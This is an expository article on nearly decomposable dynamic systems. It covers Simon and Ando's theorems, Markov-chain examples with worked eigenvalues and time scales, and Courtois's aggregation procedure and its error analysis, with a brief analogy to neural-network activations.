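# Near-decomposability and the aggregation of variables in dynamic systems

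## What is a nearly decomposable system?

A nearly decomposable system is one whose variables fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and only weak interactions between groups. The theory of such systems goes back to Ando and Simon (1961), who proved in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* that each group at first behaves almost as if the others did not exist, and that afterwards one number per group is enough to track the whole system. Economists and computer scientists have since used the result to replace large models with small ones. Philosophers of science have used the underlying idea to ask when a complex system has parts that can be studied separately.

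### Simon's building

The usual illustration is a building, which *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) took from the earlier article. The outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls between the rooms insulate them well but not perfectly, and thin partitions, which hardly insulate, divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures differ widely from cubicle to cubicle and from room to room. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days, the whole building has almost a single temperature.

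Simon gives numbers for a small imaginary version with eight cubicles in three rooms. Each pair of cubicles has a coefficient, the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of difference. The coefficient is 100 for two cubicles that share a partition, 1 or 2 for two that share a room wall, and zero for two that share neither. Arranging the coefficients in a square table, with each room's cubicles side by side, puts all the large entries in smaller squares along the diagonal. Not every entry in those squares is large, because the first and third cubicles of a room share no partition, and heat passes between them through the second. The entries need only be large enough, taken together, for heat to spread quickly through the room by some route.

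According to Simon, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the short-run behaviour of the others in the short run, but in the long run its behaviour depends on theirs "in only an aggregate way". For example, the temperature of a cool room next to a warm one depends, over a few days, on how warm the neighbouring room is as a whole. It hardly matters which of the neighbouring room's cubicles was hottest on the first morning, because heat evens out quickly through the thin partitions between them. One thermometer per room is therefore enough. A group such as the cubicles of one room is a *block*, and a quantity that stands for a whole block, such as the room's temperature, is an *aggregate variable*.

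Both propositions refer to time, and near-decomposability makes little sense without it. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, points out that whether two subsystems count as independent depends on the time-scale. Two rooms are nearly independent over an hour but not over a week. Over the first few minutes, a room can't yet be described by a single temperature, because its cubicles still differ.

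Simon gives two definitions. The first, stated in the two propositions, describes the system's behaviour. In the second, a matrix is nearly decomposable if all its entries outside the diagonal squares lie below some small number ε. This definition concerns only the strengths of the connections, so deriving the behaviour from it requires a theorem, which Ando and Simon supplied.

Simon grants that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, and a smaller share still if ε must be very small, but he holds that they are far from rare in nature. In chemistry, a covalent bond, which ties atoms into a molecule, typically has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while a hydrogen bond has about 10. Disregarding all bonds weaker than the covalent ones leaves separate molecules. In a firm, most communication runs between a person and a few superiors,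 subordinates and associates, so departmental boundaries act much like the walls. The economy fits less well. Flows of raw materials and half-finished goods do cluster within and between certain industries, but consumption has strong links to most of the other subsystems, and Simon admits that the notion needs modifying to accommodate it. His examples show that the property occurs in many fields, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs, partly because, as Simon himself noted, complex systems without this structure may to a considerable extent escape our observation and understanding.

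### States, matrices and rates of decay

A *state vector* lists the values of all the variables at one moment, such as the eight temperatures of Simon's eight cubicles. In a *linear dynamic system*, each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the present values. Heat flow is approximately linear over short time steps. In each step, a cubicle's temperature moves toward each neighbour's by a small fraction of the difference between them. The weights form a square matrix, and multiplying the state vector by this matrix gives the state one step later.

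A *Markov chain* is a system that moves at random among a fixed set of states, where the chances for the next move depend only on the present state. Its state vector holds probabilities, one for each state, which add up to 1. Its *transition matrix* Q holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step, so every row of Q adds up to 1 as well. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, who brought the theory to the analysis of computer systems, writes the whole process as

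x(t+1) = x(t)Q,

where x(t) is the row of probabilities at step t.

Suppose that a person wanders about a building with four cubicles. Cubicles 1 and 2 are in room A, and cubicles 3 and 4 are in room B. The only door between the rooms connects cubicle 2 with cubicle 3, and the person seldom goes through it. The transition matrix might be this:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
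| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Locking the door changes the two entries of 0.01 to zero. Since the person who would have gone through now stays put, 0.79 becomes 0.80 and 0.69 becomes 0.70. The new matrix is *block diagonal*, meaning that it has nonzero entries only in two squares along the diagonal, one for each room. A system is *completely decomposable* if some renumbering of its states brings its matrix into this form. It then consists of separate systems written in the same table. A *nearly decomposable* system is completely decomposable except for small entries outside the squares. Courtois and many others say "nearly completely decomposable" because they keep "nearly decomposable" for matrices in which influence between blocks may be strong in one direction.

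Courtois writes the relation between the two matrices as

Q = Q* + εC.

Q is the matrix of the actual system, with the door in use, and Q* is the block-diagonal matrix of the system with the door locked. The number ε is the *coupling strength*, which is 0.01 in the example. C is a matrix of the same size that records where the coupling acts. Here, its second row has −1 in the second column and +1 in the third, its third row has +1 in the second column and −1 in the third, and all other entries are zero. Each row of C must add up to zero because the rows of Q and Q* each add up to 1. No entry of C may exceed 1 in absolute value, so Q is close to Q* when ε is small. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) describes ε as the maximum degree of coupling between the aggregates and expresses the accuracy of the approximation partly in terms of it.

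A *stationary distribution* is a set of probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged. With the door locked, a person in room A will in time be in cubicle 1 with probability 1/3 and in cubicle 2 with probability 2/3, because the traffic then balances: 1/3 × 0.40 equals 2/3 × 0.20. In room B the probabilities are one half each. But nothing in Q* fixes how probability divides between the rooms. A person who starts in room A stays there for good. Once the door is in use, the whole chain has exactly one stationary distribution, with probability 1/7 for cubicle 1 and 2/7 for each of the others, whatever the starting point. In this example the result is the same for every positive ε, however small. So weak coupling is negligible only for a while. In the long run it decides how probability divides between the rooms, 3/7 to 4/7, while the proportions inside each room stay as they were with the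 door locked. (They stay exactly the same here because of the simple layout; in general they do so only approximately.)

*Eigenvalues* measure how fast all this happens. If the person starts in cubicle 1 with the door locked, the probability of finding them there is 1, then 0.6, 0.44, 0.376 and so on towards 1/3. The excess over 1/3 is 0.667, then 0.267, 0.107 and 0.043, each 0.4 times the one before. A pattern of deviation that shrinks by a fixed factor at each step is called a *mode*, and the factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can also be negative or complex, in which case the deviation swings back and forth as it shrinks, and the eigenvalue's absolute value determines how fast it shrinks. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 1, such as the division of probability between the two rooms when nobody can pass, does not shrink.

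With the door in use, the four eigenvalues are 1, about 0.989, 0.400 and about 0.392. The first corresponds to the stationary distribution. The two near 0.4 correspond to the fast modes, which describe the balance within the rooms and shrink to about a hundredth of their size in five steps. The slow mode, at 0.989, describes the balance between the rooms and takes roughly 400 steps to shrink as much. The distance between the slow and fast eigenvalues is the *spectral gap*. Five steps after the person starts in cubicle 1, the probabilities of being in each of the four cubicles are 0.336, 0.642, 0.016 and 0.006. The probabilities for the two cubicles in room A are already close to their final ratio of one to two, but the chance that the person is in room B is still only about 2 per cent.

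In *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, Hartfiel (1996) describes the same process by repeatedly multiplying the transition matrix Q by itself. The k-th power of Q holds the probabilities of getting from one state to another in k steps. After relatively few multiplications, the rows inside each diagonal square become nearly identical, which means it no longer matters which cubicle of a room the person started in. The starting room stops mattering only after many more multiplications.

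### The problem in economics

The theory grew out of a question about method in economics, namely what justifies studying one sector, or one total, apart from everything else. An economist who explains the price in a single market treats other prices as fixed, under the clause *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". But a change in this price may change the others, which may in turn affect it. Léon Walras objected to studying markets in isolation for this reason, as Schlicht (1985) recounts in *Isolation and Aggregation in Economics*. Schlicht replies that the objection also applies to Walras's own theory of all markets together, which takes tastes and technology as given although they are changing. Totals raise a similar problem, because macroeconomists assume laws for aggregate behaviour that are only vaguely linked to what individuals do. Alfred Marshall's practice had been to partition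 the economy and study the pieces. Boumans (2003), in *How to Design Galilean Fall Experiments in Economics*, places Simon's work in that tradition, with the difference that Simon relied on assumptions about which influences are negligible, for which phenomena and for how long. Earlier work had dealt with wholly independent subsystems. Ando and Simon allowed weak links between subsystems, and gave a single condition that justified both ignoring those links when studying a part over a short period and describing the long run by an aggregate system with one variable per part. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, presented the problem to political scientists, who also analyse systems whose variables depend on others outside the analysis.

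### Networks and interventions

A trained neural network is also a system of variables, so one can ask the same question about it that Simon asked about the building. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers produced by units in earlier layers and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's *activation*. The *weights* in these sums are constants that training has adjusted, in many small steps, to reduce the network's errors. In use, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so activations correspond roughly to the temperatures and weights to the heat coefficients. The correspondence is loose because the nonlinear functions make the network a nonlinear system, and because in the simplest networks a signal crosses a fixed number of layers once, with no long run over which the activations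 could settle. An *intervention* is an outside change that sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. A heater that holds one cubicle at 25 degrees is an intervention, provided that the walls conduct heat as before. Weinberger notes that the equations of a causal model typically indicate how an effect would respond to interventions on its causes, not only which values tend to occur together. In a network, a researcher can intervene by overwriting one activation and letting the later layers compute as usual. A description of the network with far fewer variables should predict both the network's ordinary behaviour and the results of such interventions, within some stated error. The question is whether a network has such a description only when its units fall into weakly coupled blocks, or whether it can have one for some other reason.

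## What did Simon and Ando prove?

Ando and Simon proved two theorems about the modes of a nearly decomposable system. The first is that if the coupling is weak enough, the fast modes are almost the same as they would be if the blocks were isolated. The second is that the slow modes shift weight between blocks while the states inside each block keep nearly the proportions of that block's own equilibrium. Simon's description of the building follows from these two theorems and the rate at which the powers of a number shrink.

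The theorems are simplest for Markov chains, the case that Courtois treats, because every uncoupled block then has a largest eigenvalue of exactly 1. Take a chain in which states 1 and 2 form block A and states 3 and 4 form block B:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.668 |

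Only two entries in the coupled matrix Q link the blocks, and the larger gives ε = 0.032. The uncoupled matrix Q* adds their probability back to the diagonal, raising 0.57 to 0.60 and 0.668 to 0.70. Without coupling, block A settles at probabilities of 1/3 in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2, and its fast mode has an eigenvalue of 0.4. Block B settles at 3/8 and 5/8, with a fast eigenvalue of 0.2. The eigenvalues of Q are 1, 0.971, 0.377 and 0.190.

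### Splitting the motion into modes

After t steps the probabilities are x(t) = x(0)Qᵗ, so the task is to understand the powers of Q. If all the eigenvalues differ, there is a matrix Z(λ) for each eigenvalue λ such that

Q = Σ λ Z(λ).

The entry zᵢⱼ(λ) is the amount that the mode contributes at the outset to the probability of state j, when the chain starts in state i. Multiplying one of these matrices by itself gives the same matrix again, and multiplying two different ones gives zero. All the cross terms therefore vanish when Q is multiplied by itself, and only the eigenvalues change:

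Qᵗ = Z(1) + Σ λᵗ Z(λ) over the slow modes + Σ λᵗ Z(λ) over the fast modes.

Z(1) is permanent. A chain with n states in N blocks has N − 1 slow modes, whose eigenvalues are close to 1, and n − N fast ones. For the four-state chain started in state 1, the formula gives

x(t) = (0.219, 0.439, 0.137, 0.206) + 0.971ᵗ × (0.092, 0.215, −0.116, −0.191) + fast terms.

The fast terms add up to (0.689, −0.654, −0.021, −0.014) at the start, and after six steps nothing in them exceeds 0.003.

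When ε is small enough, the modes divide unambiguously into slow and fast. Eigenvalues vary continuously with the entries of a matrix, and Q* has the eigenvalue 1 exactly N times, once for each block. Courtois writes δ* for the smallest distance that separates the other eigenvalues of Q* from one another and from 1. In the example, δ* is 0.2, the distance between the eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.2. For small enough ε, every eigenvalue of Q is much closer than δ* to its counterpart in Q*, so N of them are close to 1 and the rest are well away from it. In the example, no eigenvalue of Q differs from its counterpart by more than 0.03.

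### The two theorems

The theorem on fast modes compares Q with Q* entry by entry. For any positive number ξ, however small, there is a positive number ε₁ such that, whenever ε is below ε₁,

|zᵢⱼ(λ) − z*ᵢⱼ(λ*)| < ξ

for every fast eigenvalue λ and all states i and j. Here λ* is the eigenvalue of Q* that λ approaches as ε shrinks, and z*ᵢⱼ(λ*) is the corresponding entry for the uncoupled chain. In the example, the first row of Z for the eigenvalue 0.377 is (0.699, −0.660, 0.053, −0.092). The uncoupled chain has (0.667, −0.667, 0, 0) in its place. The largest discrepancy in that row is 0.092, and it drops to about 0.008 if the two crossing entries are ten times smaller.

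For the slow modes the statement has a different form. Let v*ⱼ be the share of state j in its own block's equilibrium, such as 1/3 for state 1. For any positive number ω there is a positive number ε₂ such that, whenever ε is below ε₂,

|zᵢⱼ(λ) − α(I, J, λ) v*ⱼ| < ω

for every slow eigenvalue λ, for λ = 1 as well, and for every state i in block I and every state j in block J. The factor α depends on the two blocks and on the mode, but not on which states within the blocks one picks. So within a block the entries of a slow mode stand in almost fixed proportions, and it hardly matters from which state of a block the chain started. For the eigenvalue 0.971, a start in state 1 gives the row (0.092, 0.215, −0.116, −0.191) and a start in state 2 gives (0.108, 0.252, −0.136, −0.224). In both rows the two entries for block A divide as 30 to 70, where the block's own equilibrium has 33 to 67. Those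 for block B divide as 37.7 to 62.3, against 37.5 to 62.5.

Courtois's derivation shows why the two statements differ. It computes Z(λ) from Q using Sylvester's formula, which multiplies together the matrices Q − μI for all the other eigenvalues μ, where I is the identity matrix, and divides by the product of the differences λ − μ. If λ belongs to a fast mode, δ* keeps all those differences away from zero as ε shrinks, so Z(λ) moves smoothly to its value for the uncoupled chain. If λ belongs to a slow mode, its differences from 1 and from the other slow eigenvalues shrink to zero. The numerator and denominator then vanish together, and Q* alone no longer determines the result, which depends on where the coupling acts. As in the locked-door example, Q* contains no information about how probability divides between the rooms.

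What Q* does fix is the proportions inside the blocks, and a short calculation shows why. Each row of Z(λ) is a multiple of a single pattern u that satisfies uQ = λu. Since Q* = Q − εC, one step of the uncoupled chain turns u into

uQ* = λu − εuC.

With λ close to 1 and ε close to zero, this is almost u itself. If no block splits into unconnected pieces, the only patterns that Q* leaves exactly unchanged are those in which every block has its own equilibrium proportions, whatever its total. So u must be close to such a pattern.

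### Three times

Time enters the analysis through the powers λᵗ, not through the theorems themselves. Courtois, following Simon and Ando, defines three times. After T1, the fast terms are negligible. Until T2, the powers of the slow eigenvalues are close to 1, so the slow terms have hardly changed. After T3, the slow terms are negligible too, and only Z(1) remains. Each of these times depends on a tolerance that the analyst chooses.

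T1 stays put as ε goes to zero. It depends only on the fast eigenvalues and their matrices, which by the first theorem converge to those of Q*, and Q* does not contain ε. T2 and T3 behave quite differently. In the four-state chain the slow eigenvalue is roughly 1 − cε, where c is a constant of about 0.94, so its t-th power is close to e^(−cεt). That quantity depends on ε and t only through their product. If ε is ten times smaller, the slow mode takes ten times as many steps to shrink by the same amount, and both times grow without limit. (T3 exists only if ε is not zero and the coupling really connects the blocks. Otherwise some slow eigenvalue is exactly 1 and its term never fades.)

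For the four-state chain, let T1 be the first step at which the powers of both fast eigenvalues are below 0.005, T2 the last step at which the power of the slow eigenvalue is above 0.9, and T3 the first step at which it is below 0.005. Shrinking the two crossing entries together gives:

| Crossing entries | Slow eigenvalue | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 and 0.032 | 0.9711 | 6 | 3 | 181 |
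| 0.003 and 0.0032 | 0.9970 | 6 | 35 | 1,770 |
| 0.0003 and 0.00032 | 0.9997 | 6 | 351 | about 17,700 |

Simon and Ando's argument needs T1 to come well before T2. T1 is fixed and T2 grows as ε shrinks, so a small enough ε always achieves this. The original chain, with ε = 0.032, fails at these tolerances because its slow mode loses more than a tenth of its size before the fast modes have died away. If the tolerated loss is raised to a fifth, T2 is 7, just after T1.

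### Four stages

When the times fall in the order T1, T2, T3, they divide the system's history into four stages. The first, before T1, is the *short-run dynamics*. The slow terms have not changed noticeably, so all the visible movement comes from the fast terms, which are nearly the same for Q as for Q*. Each block therefore moves towards its own equilibrium as if the others were absent. The second stage, between T1 and T2, is the *short-run equilibrium*. The fast terms have died out and the slow ones have still not changed noticeably, so the proportions inside every block have settled, but the blocks are out of balance with one another.

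The *long-run dynamics* last from T2 to T3. During this period the slow terms shrink, and by the second theorem they move all the states of a block up or down together. A single aggregate variable can therefore stand for the block, and a small aggregate matrix can describe how the blocks affect each other. After T3 the system is in *long-run equilibrium*, and only the permanent term remains.

Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, describe the two middle stages. Let cᵢ be the equilibrium proportions inside block i. During "short-term stabilization", the state vector is approximately (α₁c₁, α₂c₂, …), where the starting point determines the constant weights α. During "middle-run evolution", it is approximately (β₁c₁, β₂c₂, …), where the weights β change with time but the proportions c stay the same.

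Ignoring other blocks and summarising a block by one number are therefore separate simplifications, which hold at different times. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues make this point explicitly in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, which applies the theory to evolving populations. At first a system is decomposable but not aggregable, because the blocks are independent but still changing internally. Then for a while it is both. Later it is still aggregable but no longer decomposable.

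The table below shows the original chain starting in state 1. The last two columns give the share of block A's probability that is in state 1 and the share of block B's that is in state 3. If the blocks were isolated, these shares would settle at 0.333 and 0.375.

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Total in A | State 1's share of A | State 3's share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
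| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| 1 | 0.570 | 0.400 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.970 | 0.588 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.548 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.953 | 0.425 | 0.682 |
| 3 | 0.341 | 0.600 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.941 | 0.362 | 0.556 |
| 6 | 0.298 | 0.617 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.916 | 0.326 | 0.467 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.599 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.887 | 0.325 | 0.443 |
| 25 | 0.263 | 0.542 | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.805 | 0.327 | 0.415 |
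| 50 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.110 | 0.161 | 0.729 | 0.330 | 0.405 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.450 | 0.130 | 0.195 | 0.674 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| Limit | 0.219 | 0.439 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.658 | 0.333 | 0.399 |

Block A behaves as the theory predicts. State 1's share of the total in A falls from 1 to 0.326 in six steps and then barely changes, while the total itself keeps falling for well over a hundred steps. The imbalance between the blocks halves every 23 or 24 steps. The total in A is 0.148 above its limit at step 25 and 0.071 above it at step 50.

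The approximation looks worse in block B. At step 6, state 3 holds 47 per cent of B's probability, compared with 37.5 per cent in B's own equilibrium. This happens because all probability arriving from A enters through state 3, and while B is nearly empty, recent arrivals make up much of its total. The discrepancy is consistent with the theorem, which bounds absolute errors in the entries, not errors in the shares. Block B holds only 0.084 of the probability at that step, so the error is less than 0.01 in either state. From step 4 onwards, multiplying each block's total by its own equilibrium proportions gives all four probabilities to within 0.01. In the limit, state 3's share of B is 0.399 rather than 0.375, because ε is small but not zero.

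### Systems that are not Markov chains

Simon and Ando proved their result for linear systems in general, where an isolated block need not conserve anything and its largest eigenvalue need not be 1. Isolated blocks may then grow or decay at different rates, so comparing λ with 1 no longer separates slow modes from fast ones. Shpak and colleagues reproduce the general argument, which sorts the influences on a variable by size. The modes of the variable's own block contribute at full strength, while those of other blocks are multiplied by a small factor ξ, which the first theorem shows can be made as small as one likes. The full-strength terms dominate early on. But the leading mode of the whole system outlasts all others, so it eventually dominates even the variables it affects only through ξ. The three times are when the ratios between these groups of terms pass chosen bounds.

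This setting requires a further condition, which Iwasaki and Bhandari explain for systems in continuous time in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*. Every block must have one primary mode that decays more slowly than its other modes, since a single number can't represent a block with two long-lived patterns. The primary mode of each block must also decay more slowly than every non-primary mode of every other block. An aggregate description keeps only the primary modes, so without this condition it would discard a mode that lasts longer than one it keeps. Their example, four species in two predator-prey pairs, easily meets the condition. The primary modes decay at rates of about 0.57 and 2.6 per unit of time, and the others at about 49.5 and 47.4.

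### Later proofs

Because Hartfiel works with the powers of the transition matrix, his 1996 proof for Markov chains, which he calls qualitative, lets one see the stages without computing a single mode. Take two blocks, and let F₁ and F₂ be the matrices that the diagonal squares approach once their rows have become nearly identical. Later every square becomes a multiple of the F in its own column, and the powers approach

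| | Columns of block A | Columns of block B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rows of block A** | αF₁ | βF₂ |
| **Rows of block B** | αF₁ | βF₂ |

where α and β are the long-run totals of the blocks if the rows of F₁ and F₂ add up to 1. The four-state chain shows both phases. In its sixth power the two rows of the upper left square are (0.298, 0.617) and (0.309, 0.650), and those of the lower right square are (0.352, 0.561) and (0.340, 0.541), while the rows of A and the rows of B are still very different from each other. By the 200th power all four rows agree to within 0.003. Being qualitative, the proof establishes this order of events but puts no figure on ε.

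*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach that shows more clearly why small errors do not accumulate over a long run. It requires a time T at which, for every block, a walker who starts inside has probably not left (retention), and a walker who has stayed has about the same probability of being in any given state wherever it started (mixing). By step 6 in the four-state chain, mixing is almost complete, and a walker placed at random in A has remained there throughout with probability 0.935, compared with 0.892 for B.

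If such a T exists, then after T the state of the system is always close to one in which each block has its settled proportions, and nearly the only thing that can vary is how probability is divided between the blocks. Multiplying two probability distributions by the same transition matrix never increases the total difference between them, so an approximation that starts close to the truth stays close. Yu and colleagues conclude, without having to distinguish one fast mode from another, that a small system with one variable per block tracks the block totals at all later times.

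### The assumptions and the missing threshold

Simon and Ando assumed that the eigenvalues are distinct, and Sylvester's formula does divide by zero when two coincide. But a building with two identical rooms has coinciding eigenvalues in Q*, and nobody would expect its temperatures to behave strangely. The assumption therefore seems to be a convenience of the method of proof rather than essential to the result.

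Linearity is a more serious restriction. Qᵗ can be split into separate modes, but nothing equivalent is possible when the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Some nonlinear systems can be approximated by linear ones. Yu and colleagues linearise a model of an electrical power network near the state in which all its parts run in step, and simulations of the full nonlinear model agreed well with the aggregated one when the blocks were well chosen. This approach is justified only for small deviations from that state. The coefficients in Q must also stay the same at every step up to T3, which may be very far off when coupling is weak. An economist who uses the theorem for a long-run forecast therefore assumes that the strong links inside sectors will not change before the weak links between sectors have had time to take effect.

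The largest gap, though, is in the conclusion. Both theorems establish that a small enough ε exists, but neither gives a way to tell whether an actual system's ε is small enough. Yu and colleagues call the result "intrinsically asymptotic" for this reason, and they give a four-state chain that shows what can go wrong. States 1 and 2 form one block, and states 3 and 4 form the other. Within each block, the two states exchange probability at the rate η per step. Between blocks, the chain can move from state 1 to 3 and from state 4 to 2, each with probability δ per step, so δ is the coupling strength ε. If η is much smaller than δ, probability leaves each block faster than the block settles internally.

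If η is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, for instance, the coupling is three times weaker than in the chain tabulated above. After 200 steps, a walker who started in state 1 has a probability of about 77 per cent of being in the other block, compared with about 10 per cent for one who started in state 2. Both states are in the same block, so a description that records only block totals can't distinguish the two walkers or predict where they will be. Yu and colleagues conclude that even a modest accuracy of 0.1 requires δ to be no larger than about the smaller of the two internal rates. How weak the coupling must be therefore depends on the dynamics inside every block, and can't be determined from the crossing entries alone.

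There is also no conventional cut-off for calling a matrix nearly uncoupled. Meyer and Wessell propose a measure for symmetric matrices, the sum of the entries outside the diagonal blocks divided by the sum of all entries, but they decline to name a value below which a matrix qualifies. The theorem describes what happens as ε shrinks while Q* stays fixed. A real system has a single ε, so judging whether the approximation is good for that system requires an estimate of the error. Courtois derived one in 1975 from the coupling strength and the properties of the blocks.

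## How is the aggregate model built, and how large is its error?

Courtois turned the theorem on slow modes into a method of calculation. Each block soon settles into nearly the proportions it would have in isolation, so an analyst can calculate those proportions one block at a time and use the coupling between blocks only to find how much probability each block holds.

### The procedure

Courtois proceeds in four steps.

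1. Solve each block of Q* on its own. The result is a list of equilibrium proportions v*ᵢ, one for each state i of the block, which add up to 1.
2. For each pair of blocks I and J, take every state i of I and add up its probabilities of moving to the states of J. Then average these sums, with the proportions as weights: q(I, J) = Σᵢ v*ᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ. These averages form the aggregate matrix.
3. Solve the aggregate matrix for its stationary distribution, which gives a total X(I) for each block.
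4. Multiply back. The estimate for state i of block I is X(I) v*ᵢ.

The first two steps introduce the approximation. The chance of leaving a block generally depends on where in the block the walker is, so it changes while the block is still settling. After T1, the time by which the fast modes have faded, the proportions within the block barely change, so the chance of leaving can be treated as constant.

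In the four-state chain, the block proportions are (1/3, 2/3) and (3/8, 5/8). The only way from A to B is the entry of 0.03 in the row of state 1, which holds a third of A's probability, so the aggregate rate from A to B is 0.01. The rate from B to A is 5/8 × 0.032, or 0.02. The aggregate matrix is therefore

| From | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.98 |

and its stationary distribution is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Multiplying back gives an estimate for every state:

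| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Total in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.2222 | 0.4444 | 0.1250 | 0.2083 | 0.6667 |
| Exact | 0.2193 | 0.4386 | 0.1365 | 0.2056 | 0.6579 |
| Difference | +0.0029 | +0.0058 | −0.0115 | +0.0027 | +0.0088 |

The aggregate matrix also predicts how the totals change, provided it starts late enough. Its slow eigenvalue is 0.97, compared with 0.971 for the full chain. If the chain starts in state 1, running the aggregate matrix from step 0 gives a total for A of 0.944 after six steps. This is 0.028 too high because the chain started in the only state of A that has an exit. Starting the aggregate matrix from the true total at step 6 instead keeps its predictions within 0.01 of the true values from then on.

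The procedure saves no work with four states, but real models are much larger. *A Two-Stage Iteration for Solving Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains* (Stewart, Stewart and McAllister, 1984) analyses a model of a computer shared by 50 terminals, with 1,116 states in 51 blocks of at most 31 states each. Courtois's procedure replaces one system of 1,116 equations with 51 small systems and a final one of 51 equations. The arithmetic needed for ordinary elimination grows with the cube of the number of equations, so the procedure needs roughly 1,400 times less if neither calculation takes advantage of the zeros in the matrix.

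### Where the error comes from

The estimate is exact for the proportions in block A but wrong for those in block B. Probability both enters and leaves A through state 1, so the exchange with B does not change the proportions inside A. In B, probability enters through state 3 and leaves through state 4, so there must be a steady net flow from state 3 to state 4. This makes state 3's share of the block 0.399 instead of the estimated 0.375.

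The size of this effect follows from the equation for the stationary distribution π. Since π = πQ and Q = Q* + εC,

π − πQ* = επC.

For block B, the right-hand side is the net flow from outside in one step, which is +0.0066 at state 3 and −0.0066 at state 4. The same flow arrives at every step, and B's internal mode multiplies the effect of each earlier flow by 0.2 per step. The accumulated displacement is the one-step flow times 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, so state 3 holds 0.0082 more than its isolated share of B's true total.

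That displacement also causes an error in the totals. State 4 has a smaller share of B than the procedure assumes, so the true rate from B to A is 0.0192 instead of the 0.02 in the aggregate matrix. The matrix therefore moves B's contents to A slightly too fast, and the estimated total for A is too high.

### Coupling and the spectral gap

If both crossing entries are ten times smaller, the estimate does not change, because the two aggregate rates keep the same ratio. The exact distribution moves towards the estimate, and the error for state 3 falls from 0.0115 to 0.0012. A further tenfold cut in the coupling reduces the error to 0.00012. An error roughly proportional to ε is *of order ε*, written O(ε). According to Stewart and colleagues, Courtois's estimate has this accuracy under suitable conditions, and so does a variant that takes the proportions from the diagonal squares of Q itself,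 without first adding the missing probability back.

The error is O(ε), with a constant that depends heavily on how fast the blocks settle. Suppose transitions inside B become eight times rarer, so that state 3 moves to state 4 with probability 0.0625 and state 4 to state 3 with probability 0.0375. In isolation, B still settles at 3/8 and 5/8, and the crossing entries are unchanged, so the procedure returns the same four numbers. But B's fast eigenvalue in isolation is now 0.9, which raises the multiplier from 1.25 to 10. The true probability of state 3 is 0.209, against an estimate of 0.125, so the error is seven times what it was, with the same ε.

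Courtois took account of this in his 1975 error analysis, in which the accuracy depends on the conditioning and indecomposability of the blocks as well as on the coupling strength. Conditioning measures how strongly a small change in a matrix can affect its eigenvectors. Indecomposability is how far a block is from splitting into separate pieces. A block that is close to splitting has an internal mode with an eigenvalue close to 1, as in the modified chain. Courtois also gave a procedure that uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the blocks to make estimates to order ε². Courtois and Louchard (1976) did a similar analysis for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the whole matrix.

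His 1977 book, *Decomposability*, relates the coupling ε to the spectral gap through a condition that Iwasaki and Bhandari later adopted. In a Markov chain, every slow mode must decay more slowly than every fast mode, including the fast modes of other blocks. The slow eigenvalues are below 1 by an amount of order ε, while the distance of the fast ones from 1 depends on the blocks, so the condition limits ε relative to the spectral gap. This is only a minimum requirement, since the modified chain meets it easily, with a slow eigenvalue of 0.972 and a largest fast one of 0.887, but still gives a poor estimate. An accurate estimate requires the slow eigenvalues to be much closer to 1 than the fast ones.

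Stewart and colleagues state three conditions that must hold as ε goes to zero: no block's total may vanish, the fast eigenvalues must stay at least a fixed distance from 1, and the slow ones must stay at least a fixed multiple of ε from 1. The last condition rules out cases where the links between some blocks weaken much faster than the rest, because the totals would then depend on coupling even smaller than ε.

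When these conditions hold comfortably, the estimate can be very accurate. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, reproduce a matrix of Courtois's with eight states in three blocks. Each state has a probability of at most 0.001 of leaving its block in one step. The four-step procedure gives block totals of 0.2225, 0.2775 and 0.5000, and its estimates for all eight states are within 0.0001 of the exact values.

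### Cohesiveness

Courtois also wanted a test of decomposability that could be computed directly from the matrix. The *cohesiveness* of a block is the largest eigenvalue of its diagonal submatrix in the actual matrix Q, without adding back the probability of leaving the block. It equals the long-run probability that a walker who has stayed in the block so far will still be there after one more step.

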